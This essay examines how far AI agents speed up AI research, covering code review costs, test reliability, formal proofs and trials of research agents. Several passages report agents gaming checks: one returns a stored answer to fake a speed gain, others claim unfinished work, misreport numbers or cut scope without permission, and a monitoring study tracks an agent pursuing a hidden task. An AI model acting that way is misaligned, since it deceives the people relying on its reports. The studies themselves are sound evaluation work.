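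Review labour rose only slightly more than the number of pull requests, so reviewers spent perhaps 6% more labour on each one. Most of the extra delay was probably waiting, such as the time between a reviewer's comment and the author's answer. Waiting may not waste labour if people have other work to do, but it slows a project whose next step depends on the change.

The extra review seems to have worked. Chen and Stratton found no significant change in bug reports per developer. Woodruff had argued days earlier that most teams would start approving AI code without reading it properly, but withdrew the claim after seeing these results. Woodruff points out, however, that firms that pay for engineering analytics may be more disciplined than most, and that bug report counts are a poor measure of outages.

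Hiring more reviewers would help only slowly, because people who already knew the code did 83% of the reviews, and a new employee needs time to learn it. Meanwhile, the amount of code to review keeps growing. *What are code reviews even for?* (Houck, 2026) reports that at Meta, the average human-submitted change grew by 106% in a year, measured in significant lines of code, and the number of changes per developer grew by 51%. Together, these increases imply about three times as much code per developer. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell.

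Other data also show that gains from AI shrink between writing code and finishing work. Demirer and two other economists found that AI tools increased coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity*. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) reports older data on more than 10,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells engineering analytics. Teams that used AI heavily merged 98% more pull requests but completed 21% more tasks, and review time rose by 91%. Errors don't account for all of the lost gain, since product decisions and release procedures also take people's time.

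### What a passed test is worth

Automated tests need almost no labour to run, but they may pass work that people would reject. METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined this with 18 tasks from two of the open-source projects in the original trial. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff then read 15 of its solutions, including four that had passed, and judged none ready to merge. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own and three had poor documentation, but only one had a fault in its core function.

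In a larger study by METR (2026), four maintainers from three software projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes to those projects, 265 of which had passed the SWE-bench Verified tests. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or an AI had written each change, and would have accepted only 68% of the human-written ones. After adjusting for this strictness, METR found that maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

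The share of all unacceptable work that passed the tests can differ from half, because it also depends on how many solutions failed. Suppose an agent passes the tests on 60 tasks out of 100, and 30 of those 60 solutions are unacceptable. Counting the 40 that failed, 70 solutions are unacceptable, and 30 of them, or 43%, passed the tests. This is far above the 10% in the earlier examples of imperfect verifiers. But many of the maintainers' objections were to style and readability, so the rate of false acceptance is lower if only code that does not work counts as wrong.

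The tests were better at rejecting bad work than at certifying good work. Maintainers reviewed a small sample of failed solutions to 27 problems and found only one problem where the tests had rejected a valid solution. A failed test is therefore strong evidence of a fault, so tests are a good way to reduce the number of attempts that people have to read.

The agents in this study had one attempt each and no feedback, and METR expects that better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest of the five models was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. Acceptance by maintainers rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, but the difference was not significant when METR included only the models that were the best at release. Newer models have not closed the gap on work in general. Hong tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2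 Astra at real work?*, and none met the organisation's standard for an employee.

Tests also need computers to run on. Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Anthropic's Claude Code, said in June 2026 that writing code rarely slowed her team down any more, but verification, code review and security now did. O'Reilly's *coding was never a bottleneck* adds that she singled out the systems that automatically build and test each change.

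### AI reviewers

One remedy is to have AI review the code too, and many firms already do. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). In it, 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code that those agents had written, and 45% named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. In Chen and Stratton's data, 79% of firms had adopted AI review tools, but people still did most of the reviewing.

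Adopting AI review tools does not seem to be enough to clear the backlog of code waiting for review. Murphy-Hill (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 people at a large software company and found that those who used AI review did not report less difficulty keeping up with pull requests than those who did not. This is a correlation, and teams with the longest backlogs may have been the most eager to try AI review.

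The labour an AI reviewer saves depends on the share of faults it detects and how often it raises a false alarm. The table shows what happens to 100 changes when a hypothetical reviewer flags 80% of faulty changes and 10% of sound ones.

| Faulty changes | Faults caught | Faults missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 24 | 6 | 7 | 77% |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 9 | 47% |
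| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 9.8 | 14% |

If agents improve and the reviewer does not, fewer faults get through, but most of the remaining alarms are false. Cutting faulty changes from 30 to 2 reduces the alarms that people must investigate only from 31 to about 11. Six out of seven of those are false, so people may stop taking alarms seriously. The amount of checking will fall in proportion to errors only if the false-alarm rate falls too.

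A better reviewing model could improve both rates, but the model that did the work also matters. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes an experiment in which one model monitored another and flagged runs where the agent was secretly pursuing a second task. The monitor's accuracy depended on the relative strength of the two models. If this also holds for ordinary mistakes, a company that upgrades its agents and reviewers together may catch about the same share of mistakes as before. Ordinary mistakes are different, though, because the agent isn't trying to hide them.

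### Formal proof

A formal proof breaks an argument into logical steps that a computer can check, so no one has to read them or trust a reviewer's judgement. For a long time, the hard part was writing such proofs. Verifying seL4, the kernel (core) of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

AI has greatly reduced that labour. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic reports that Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in a project with its partner Theorem. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it found. The comparison with seL4 is loose because the projects proved different things. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires. One of the new proofs covers a library for RISC-V chips. It shows that single-threaded test programs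 built from the library cannot crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size, though they could still calculate the wrong answer.

Computers can check proofs that are too long for a person to read. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. At a thousand lines a day, a person would need about 47 years to read it. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its main library, certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

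People still have to check that the computer has proved the right statement. Suppose a programmer asks for proof that a sorting program always returns its items in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because the programmer forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input. For the Riemann hypothesis, this part of the check takes little work, since the statement is short and mathematicians have agreed on its meaning for generations.

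Some faults in AI research could have equally clear specifications. In principle, a proof could show that a training program keeps copied layers identical, the property that failed in BLOOM's training. But the Monday error would be much harder to rule out. A specification could require that no question appear word for word in both the training and test sets, but the faulty split would satisfy it because the shared questions were worded differently. Nobody has an exact definition of when two questions are the same in substance, and a claim such as "this method makes models reason better" is even harder to define.

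### Confirming an experiment

Claims about training methods need experiments, and one run of each method is rarely enough. Training starts from random numbers and uses data in random order, so two runs of the same method get different scores, and a small gain may be luck.

Suppose a team wants a test that detects a real gain of size d four times in five and approves a worthless method only one time in twenty. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of σ, the team needs about

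12.4 × (σ/d)²

runs of each method. A gain as large as σ takes about 12 runs of each, and a gain half that size takes about 50. As a field uses up its large improvements, confirming the remaining ones therefore takes much more computing.

Teams can save most of this by repeating only the promising results. If two of 100 ideas are good, an average of 1.6 good ideas and 4.9 worthless ones will pass the test above, so only about a quarter of the apparent successes are real. Testing those six or seven again leaves an average of 1.3 good ideas and about 0.25 worthless ones. The second round adds less than 7% to the number of tests and raises the share of real successes to 84%. But it removes only chance errors, not errors that every run shares, such as those caused by leaked test questions.

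Checking whether a result holds for larger models is harder. The computing needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its size times the amount of training text, and developers usually increase both. A model ten times larger, trained on ten times as much text, takes about 100 times the computing. Comparing two methods with 12 small runs each would then use about a quarter of the computing of one run at the larger size. Repeating the comparison at the larger size would use as much computing as 2,400 small runs.

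Small runs, however many, cannot show what happens only in large ones. Some abilities are too weak to measure in small models, and some faults appear only on large equipment. For example, BLOOM's copies could not have drifted apart on a single chip. Researchers usually test a method at several small sizes and extrapolate, because companies can seldom afford a second full-size run with the old method for comparison.

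Agents can prepare these experiments, monitor them and stop the hopeless ones early, which saves labour and some computing. But the remaining runs still take weeks. Faster chips make a run of a given size cheaper, but the experiments need larger runs with each generation of models.

### When delegation pays

Delegating a task saves labour when

instruction + checking + expected repair < the time to do the work yourself.

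A person can often repair a failed attempt instead of asking for a new one, so the earlier comparison of review time with success rate should also include repair time. METR's study of 18 tasks provides rough numbers. The tasks took maintainers 78 minutes on average. METR's staff estimated that repairing a solution would take 26 minutes if it had passed the tests and 42 minutes on average across all 15 solutions, which implies about 48 minutes if it had failed. The table adds assumed times of 10 minutes for instruction and 15 for checking.

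| Minutes of human time per task | 38% pass the tests | 90% pass the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 10 | 10 |
| Checking | 15 | 15 |
| Repairing solutions that passed | 10 | 23 |
| Repairing solutions that failed | 30 | 5 |
| **Total** | **65** | **53** |
| Doing the work without AI | 78 | 78 |

Delegation saves time at both pass rates, even though none of the solutions was ready to merge. But raising the pass rate from 38% to 90% only increases the developer's speed from 1.2 to 1.5 times that of working alone, because solutions that pass still need repair. If they needed no repair, the total time at a 90% pass rate would drop to 30 minutes, with 25 of them spent on instruction and checking. After that, better agents would save little more time unless they also made their work easier to specify and check.

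At 38%, delegation saves only a little time, and it would lose time if checking took 30 minutes instead of 15. The repair estimates are also guesses by people who did not write the original code. The small saving helps to explain why developers using similar models in the randomised trial were slower with AI, though the comparison is imperfect because they worked alongside the AI instead of handing over whole tasks.

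The calculation also assumes that checking finds every fault. People wrote METR's tests alongside their own solutions, so a developer who delegates new work would not have such tests. Suppose the developer misses one in ten faulty attempts, and each missed fault later wastes 40 hours. At a 38% pass rate, the expected total rises from 65 minutes to three and a half hours. At 90%, it rises from 53 minutes to 77, which cancels almost the entire saving. A person working alone would also miss some faults, so a fair comparison counts only the additional ones. But in research, where a missed fault can spoil a month of computing, missed faults matter more than the minutes spent reading.

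### Which checks are getting cheaper

Formal proof has become easier faster than the other ways of checking, because AI now does the part that used to take years. Tests were always quick to run, and agents can write more of them, though someone must still decide what they should cover. Confirming results in large models is not getting cheaper in the same way, because the main expense is computing. The evidence on AI reviewers is too mixed to show a trend.

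Human review of each finished piece of work has become more expensive, at least at the firms Chen and Stratton studied. They also simulated how the pace of review could affect software output over five years. If review continues at its current pace, output rises by 58% by 2031 and then levels off. If review speeds up as fast as coding, output rises by 341%, to 2.8 times the level in the slower case. The simulation covers ordinary software firms, and its two review speeds are assumptions, not predictions.

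Firms can also reduce human review by reading less of the code. Developers in Murphy-Hill's study found it most useful when their organisations put more resources into review, had authors check more of their own code before submitting it, and directed reviewers to the most important concerns. Reviewers were already shifting their attention from details to design and intent. That works when tests or proofs can check the details. In an experiment, a detail such as how someone split the data can determine the result, so researchers can safely skip less.

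## Trials of agents doing AI research

How much checking researchers can skip depends on how agents fail when they run experiments on their own. Several trials from 2026 followed agents through many stages of a project and recorded where the work failed. In some runs, a small error carried over into later work. In others, the agent missed a problem, or noticed it and continued anyway. In still others, every step worked, but the agent had chosen a weak test or an uninteresting idea. Better checking could remove many of the small errors, but a per-step error rate does not measure poor judgement.

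### A loop that makes mistakes cheap

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy designed autoresearch, a loop in which most of an AI agent's mistakes do little harm. The agent may edit only one file, the program that trains a small language model. It makes a change, trains the model for five minutes and gets one score for how well the model predicts text it has not seen. The loop keeps the change if the score is the best so far and otherwise restores the previous version.

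According to an article published by O'Reilly, Karpathy's own run completed 700 experiments in 48 hours and kept 20 improvements, which together made training 11% faster. About 97% of the experiments produced no improvement, but failures hardly matter in a search like this because each took only minutes and left no changes in the code.

The article's writer then ran a similar loop overnight on a rented chip. The agent kept 9 of 40 changes, reduced the model's loss by 5.9% and cut its memory use from 44 to 17 gigabytes. The gains stopped after about 30 experiments. Whenever the agent saved the file, a linter, which tidies code automatically, had been changing one of the learning rates from 0.5 to 0.3. Learning rates set the size of each adjustment to the model. The agent compared saved versions of the file but never looked at the version that ran.

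The loop spent about four hours testing ideas at a setting the agent had not chosen. Nothing crashed, every score looked plausible, and the agent never noticed the mistake. Automatic reversal could not correct the setting because it undid only the agent's own changes. The earlier gains survived, so the mistake did not compound. Three lines of code that checked the file before each experiment would have been enough to catch it.

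### What an agent's improvements are worth

In July 2026, METR proposed a way to compare this kind of optimisation with human work. An agent's *expenditure horizon* is the budget at which people and the agent would achieve the same improvement. On smaller budgets the agent achieves more than people, but on larger ones it achieves less, because agents tend to find a few easy gains quickly and then run out of ideas.

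METR tried the measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. Two leading contributors told METR that six of their records, which added up to a 9.8% improvement, had taken about 140 hours. From these interviews and a model's estimates for the other records, METR estimated that people needed about 16 hours per 1% improvement, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. An agent whose gains stop at 1% therefore has a horizon of about $2,500, provided it spends less than that to reach 1%.

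Six models each worked alone, starting from the contest's 78th record, with up to $10,000 to spend over five days. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but their gains were noise and disappeared when METR reran the programs, so their horizons were zero or close to it. The other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, making training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. METR estimates that people had put about $250,000 of labour into the contest.

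An agent that keeps every variant that beats the record can be expected to keep some that did so by chance, especially if it tries many. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants, and METR screened out flukes by rerunning each apparent improvement at least 40 times.

The contest's maintainer called the agents' changes "mostly fiddling with knobs" and expected them to be less useful for other models. More checking would not have fixed this other weakness, and an error count would miss it because most of the changes worked. The maintainer judged about 70% of the ideas from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 good enough to merge, and these accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. GPT-5.5 found one good improvement by measuring how long each training step took and then rewriting the program that loads the data. But it also stopped training part of the network once the loss came within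 about 0.001 of the target, a trick suited only to this contest.

The dollar figures are very uncertain. The horizon of Opus 4.8 would fall to $120 if a 1% improvement cost people $1,000 to achieve, and rise to $14,400 if it cost them $10,000. METR thinks it probably underestimated the human effort, which would make the horizons too short. Earlier AI contributions had also used up some of the easy gains.

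The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR did not test Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5. Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* covers them in 153 runs on a related contest. Fable 5 closed 82% of the gap to the human record, compared with 39% for Opus 4.8 and 8% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also ran for longer, but it already led after the first 24 hours, when the figures were about 41%, 16% and 8%. Newer models are clearly better at this work, though these results do not compare their cost with the price of human labour.

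### Slips that spread

Errors do more damage when later stages build on them. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) describes four attempts to turn a machine-learning idea into a paper, three of which failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro did the planning and evaluation, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote and ran the code.

Errors clearly compounded in one of the failures. The agent made a mistake when it rebuilt the baseline, the existing method that the new one had to beat, and then kept simplifying the experiment instead of finding the cause. In another attempt, training hit time limits after completing only 1% of its steps. The agent treated the slowness as a fault and replaced the planned method with a more familiar one, so the experiment no longer tested the original idea. Trehan and Chopra also saw agents announce success when the baseline had reached less than a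 tenth of its published score.

The fourth attempt produced a paper about why one way of detecting harmful prompts fails. A conference that required AI systems as first authors accepted it, along with 47 of the other 253 valid submissions. People had ended most of the failed experiments and toned down the paper's claims. All the models date from 2025, and Trehan and Chopra did not repeat the attempts with newer ones.

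Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026) tested agents more systematically in *ResearchGym*. They took five papers that leading conferences had singled out in 2025, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked agents to beat the remaining baselines. GPT-5 had three runs at each paper, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per run. It beat the baseline in one of the 15 runs and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The successful run was 31% better than the baseline on one of the task's two measures and 8% worse on the other, and overall it also beat the published method.

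To test whether GPT-5 lacked ideas or failed to carry them out, Garikaparthi and colleagues gave it the central idea of each missing method, but it still did not beat the baselines. In one case, GPT-5 identified the need for a generator of artificial training examples, but the generator it built never produced any, and the run scored 71 against the original paper's 4,101. Difficulty carrying out ideas seems to have limited GPT-5 more than a lack of ideas did.

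Its ideas were also repetitive. More than 20 runs on one task used the same basic recipe under different names, which limits what extra attempts can add. Giving the best run on each task another 12 hours and $10 did not improve the results either. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, the newest models in the study, were similarly unreliable.

### Setbacks and recovery

Some ResearchGym runs failed because agents misread the state of their own experiments. In a run with Opus 4.5, a training job's log stopped updating at 12:57. The agent checked the log at least six times between 20:46 and 22:13 and noted that its timestamp hadn't changed, but it decided the output was probably delayed and kept waiting for a job that had crashed. In another run, GPT-5 made the opposite mistake when it took empty logs as a sign of failure and cancelled three jobs after 52 minutes.

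In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents suffer setbacks and how well they recover. Seven models attempted 36 tasks three times each, for 756 runs of up to 12 hours. The tasks included training models, speeding up programs and writing code for AI chips. An automatic verifier scored the work after each round. The recovery credit in the table combines two measures, how much of a lost score the agent regained and how quickly.

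| Model | Setbacks per round | Recovery credit | Share of best score kept at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.4% | 71% | 98% |
| GLM-5.2 | 6.7% | 70% | 96% |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | 61% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 7.0% | 54% | 80% |
| Kimi-K2.7-Code | 7.7% | 53% | 93% |
| LongCat-2.0 | 5.2% | 52% | 96% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.9% | 32% | 99% |

Six of the seven models kept at least 93% of their best score, even though several recovered poorly from individual setbacks. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged fewer than three rounds per run, so it had little chance to recover. The figures probably overstate how well agents would recover in ordinary research, where no verifier immediately reveals a setback.

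Repeated attempts also helped. The gap between the best and worst models, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.237 points when Li and colleagues averaged each model's three runs, but 0.122 when they took each model's best run. With a reliable score to choose by, three attempts therefore removed about half of the weakest model's disadvantage.

Simple advice could prevent some failures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's notes on what it had learned from earlier tasks stressed checking the rules, verifying results and undoing bad changes. On 19 new tasks, the model scored zero in 13 of 57 runs without the notes and in none with them. But notes can also carry a bad habit from one project to the next. Gemini 3.1 Pro noted down a trick for returning prepared answers, then used it when its task was to speed up a standard calculation. It stored the answer during the warm-up and returned it during the timed test, which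 raised its best score by 0.62 points without making the calculation faster.

Even the good solutions were rarely original. Li and colleagues examined each model's best solution to each task, 252 in all, and counted only three as new approaches. The rest mostly adapted or combined known techniques. Such work can still be valuable, especially in making systems more efficient, but making fewer errors would not by itself make it more original. The runs ended in July 2026, so they include no models released since.

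### Papers that do not match the work

Agents can also introduce errors when they write up their work. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon University and other institutions, tested nine agents on writing follow-ups to 15 scientific papers. Most of the papers were about physics, chemistry, materials or quantum computing, and a few were about machine learning. Scientists who had worked on the original papers proposed directions for the follow-ups and set the conditions for success.

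None of the 135 resulting papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. In 90 papers the text did not match the code, in 85 some numbers contradicted the agent's records, and in 68 the agent claimed work it had not completed. A paper failed if it broke a single rule, so even a small error rate could make it fail.

| Model | Integrity rules met | Papers that met every rule |
|---|---|---|
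| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 11 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 of 15 |

Errors compound across rules in the same way as they do across steps. If each paper had to meet 14 independent rules, a success rate of 97.8% per rule would let 73% of papers pass, and a rate of 90.4% would let 24% pass. These pass rates are close to the results for GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5. A modest drop in how often a model breaks each rule can therefore take it from mostly failing to mostly passing. The combined result looks so bad, even though the newest model usually passed, because the five other agents failed on every paper.

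The pass rates also depend on the judge. GPT-6 Astra graded all the papers, including its own. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a model from another company grade 30 of them. That model ranked the groups of agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numerical claims by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. These errors are closer to mislabeling than to fabrication, but they can mislead a reader just as badly. A program that only checked whether each number appeared somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of the misplaced ones.

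A stricter program also checked whether the surrounding text pointed to the right result. It was correct for 78 of the 85 numbers it certified, but it could certify only about a quarter of all the claims, and most of the claims it didn't certify were sound too. So automatic checks can save people some of the work of tracing numbers, but not most of it yet.

Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 runs to see why the agents had not caught such problems themselves. In 58, the agent was too lenient in checking its own work. In 34, it recognised that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of fixing it. In 21, it reduced the scope of the work without permission.

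In one example, a check repeated the error it should have caught. Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods at two settings, but its launch program left out one setting. Fable 5 then built a completion check from the program's list of experiments instead of the original plan. The check reported that all 41 experiments had finished, although four planned ones had never started. Later reviews relied on the same check, so repeating them could not have revealed the missing experiments.

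### Good engineering, weak research

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, designed their six-day trial to test judgement as well as execution. One research question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new tables of data differ from those a model is used to. The researchers who had written the original, unpublished papers graded the agents' work as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave the agents' two papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

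Ordinary mistakes were not the main problem. The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired almost every technical fault without human help. A helper agent invented or misreported a result five times, and the main agent caught it each time. When a further experiment seemed to overturn one paper's conclusion, the agent checked the statistics and found the error. The agents also reported negative results honestly.

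Kirgis and colleagues identified five recurring failures:

- The agents misjudged what good research requires. They rejected promising ideas after testing them on small, artificial or hand-picked data.
- They did not respond creatively to criticism. AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human experts, but the agents mostly added caveats or narrowed their claims.
- They did not backtrack far enough. One agent discarded six approaches within 14 hours and never tried a fundamentally different one in the days that remained.
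- They managed time and money badly. Both spent less than half of their $3,000 budget for model use, and one settled on a method after five hours of a planned 42 hours of exploration.
- They gradually stopped following instructions. Both papers exceeded the conference's page limit, which would have led to automatic rejection.

Software could easily enforce a page limit, and stricter rules might make agents explore for longer. Backtracking is harder because the agent must first decide that the whole approach is failing, not just the latest experiment. AI reviewers might help if they can tell good work from bad, but the trial doesn't show whether they can. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds, but both papers were poor, so it may simply reject everything.

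The sample is very small, with two research questions and five runs, two of them pilots. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already chosen their own approaches to the same questions. Several of the study's leaders acknowledge that they are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions had similar problems, though it spent its whole budget in just over two days. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test Opus 5 and Fable 5, but Anthropic had deliberately limited Fable 5's abilities in frontier AI research.

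Comparing this trial with the ResearchGym results suggests that the main difficulty has moved from carrying out experiments to choosing them. GPT-5 often failed even when it had the right idea, while Opus 4.8 did the engineering but chose weak tests. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed and Opus 4.8 had a far larger budget. Later models may have improved further, although in November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues also found weaknesses in work that needs judgement.

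It is unclear how much these weaknesses slow AI progress. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* does not settle whether self-improvement depends on open-ended research or could come mostly from tasks with a clear score. People can also supply the missing judgement by choosing the question and telling the agent when a test is too weak. The expenditure-horizon study and the six-day trial measured agents working alone, so neither shows how much faster a good researcher could work with them.

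## What AI companies' own records show

At AI companies, agents rarely carry out a whole project alone. Researchers choose the agents' tasks, step in when something goes wrong and decide what to do with the results. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic published figures on this work in the second half of 2026. The figures cover real research with current models, but each company chose its own measures, and outsiders can check little of the underlying data.

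### Success rates at OpenAI

OpenAI's figures come closest to measuring failure directly. The company has an AI agent classify researchers' coding-agent sessions as successes or failures, and groups the tasks by how long they would take a person, as estimated. In September, OpenAI reported that success rates had generally risen from January to July. But people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours.

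In November, OpenAI published rates for tasks that agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the figures.

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Some of the remaining tasks succeeded with help. If half the successes on the longer tasks needed help, the 13% in March would mean that agents and people together completed about 26%. This is only a rough estimate, because OpenAI changed its method between the two reports.

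Delegating a task to AI can save labour even at a low success rate. If the task would take a person 5.7 hours, delegation saves labour at a 13% success rate when each attempt takes less than 44 minutes to review, and at a 35% rate when each takes less than two hours.

Success also varied by type of work. From August to mid-October, agents succeeded without help at 79% of tasks monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of tasks writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users. A summary line in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) puts the failure rate for the second group at 75%, but this again counts tasks completed with help as failures.

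The low rate for serving code is surprising because speed and correct output are fairly easy to test. Cunningham and colleagues also expected some of the largest gains from AI to come in running finished models more efficiently. The serving tasks may have been longer or harder. The 79% for monitoring may be too high, because a classifier can count a missed problem only if someone eventually found it. Work with a fault like the one in BLOOM's training could be counted as a success until someone noticed the fault.

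### How success falls with length

OpenAI's percentages allow a rough test of the hazard models, though the calculations here are not OpenAI's own. They place the typical task in each group at the middle of its range on a logarithmic scale. That is about 2.8 hours for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours, or twice as long, for the longer ones.

Under a constant hazard, an agent that completes 46% of the shorter tasks would complete 0.46², or 21%, of the longer ones. The observed rate was 35%. In March the prediction would have been 5%, and the observed rate was 13%. Fitting the Weibull curve, in which κ below 1 means that the hazard seems to fall as tasks get longer, gives

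κ = log₂(ln 0.35/ln 0.46) ≈ 0.44

for October, and 0.47 for March. Both are below the value of about 0.6 that Ord considered typical for models on METR's tasks.

The curve kept almost the same shape, but the total risk of failure, measured as −ln(success rate), roughly halved for both groups of tasks. Because the curve is so flat, halving the risk lengthened the 50% horizon about fourfold, from about 35 minutes to 2 hours 10 minutes. The horizon therefore doubled every 3.7 months, close to the 3.6 months in METR's November update. The agreement may be partly luck, since the March horizon is well below the shortest tasks in the data.

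The fit uses only two success rates for a curve with two parameters, so it cannot test whether the curve is the right kind. The result also depends on task lengths that OpenAI only estimates. If the typical tasks took 3 and 5 hours, κ in October would be 0.59. Random errors in the estimates would put some short tasks in the longer group and some long tasks in the shorter one, making the two success rates closer together than they should be.

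Mistakes by the classifier could matter even more. If it passed 10% of the failures in both months, the true κ would have been about 0.81 in March and 0.48 in October, a considerable change in shape.

Changes in which tasks researchers give to agents are harder to correct for. OpenAI cautions that such changes may have occurred, so the figures do not isolate improvements in the models. Suppose agents always succeed at 60% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones. If researchers reduced the share of hard tasks from 74% to 28%, the success rate would rise from 23% to 46% with no change in the agents. Researchers may also have shifted toward harder tasks, which would lower the success rate. OpenAI reported in September that they were delegating more high-level and longer tasks over time.

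Researchers can also flatten the curve by delegating a long task only when it looks especially suitable for an agent. So, as with METR's data, a low κ is not evidence that agents recover from their mistakes. The fall in risk at both lengths is more informative, though part of it may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

### Shares of code and research at Google and Anthropic

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) states that there is "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D", and that parts of the work are becoming automated but people remain involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026), AI wrote most of Google's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Google's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that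 trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment.

The 88% figure is weak evidence of how much time people saved, because a change that needed one sentence of guidance counts the same as one that a person largely wrote. If people saved time only on the other 12% of changes, and those changes took an average amount of work, coding would be at most 14% faster, but people may also have saved time on the 88%. Google's steady capability index is stronger evidence against a large acceleration, because it measures results.

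Six weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). This differs from Google's earlier account, but both could be right if the effect is recent, or if AI helped with important components without yet changing the overall trend. An interview remark without a number is weaker evidence than a formal assessment, however.

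Anthropic reports much larger shares. Infobae reported in October, from a securities filing, that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September and that daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. On a broader measure, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The measure weights tasks by how long they would take people and relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

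The 90% and 26% figures differ because writing code is only part of research. If the work Claude led took no human time and the rest were unchanged, Amdahl's law would give a speed-up of 1.35 times. If each hour of that work still needed nine minutes of human checking, the speed-up would be 1.28 times. The true figure could be higher, since Claude also helps with tasks that people lead.

Code output is an even poorer guide to research speed. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time coding, and each result still needs the same amount of code and other work. Even instant coding would then only double the number of results and the amount of useful code. A commenter makes this point under a post by Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, about an eightfold rise in code output that Anthropic had reported earlier in the year. Such a rise would mean that either the extra code contributes less per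 line than the old code did, or researchers have found ways to let code replace other work. For example, they may test many more ideas and find good ones only about as often as before.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Measuring how fast models improve avoids some of these problems. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a team equal to about two and a half full-time people worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

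The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the estimates.

| Basis of the estimate | Speed compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
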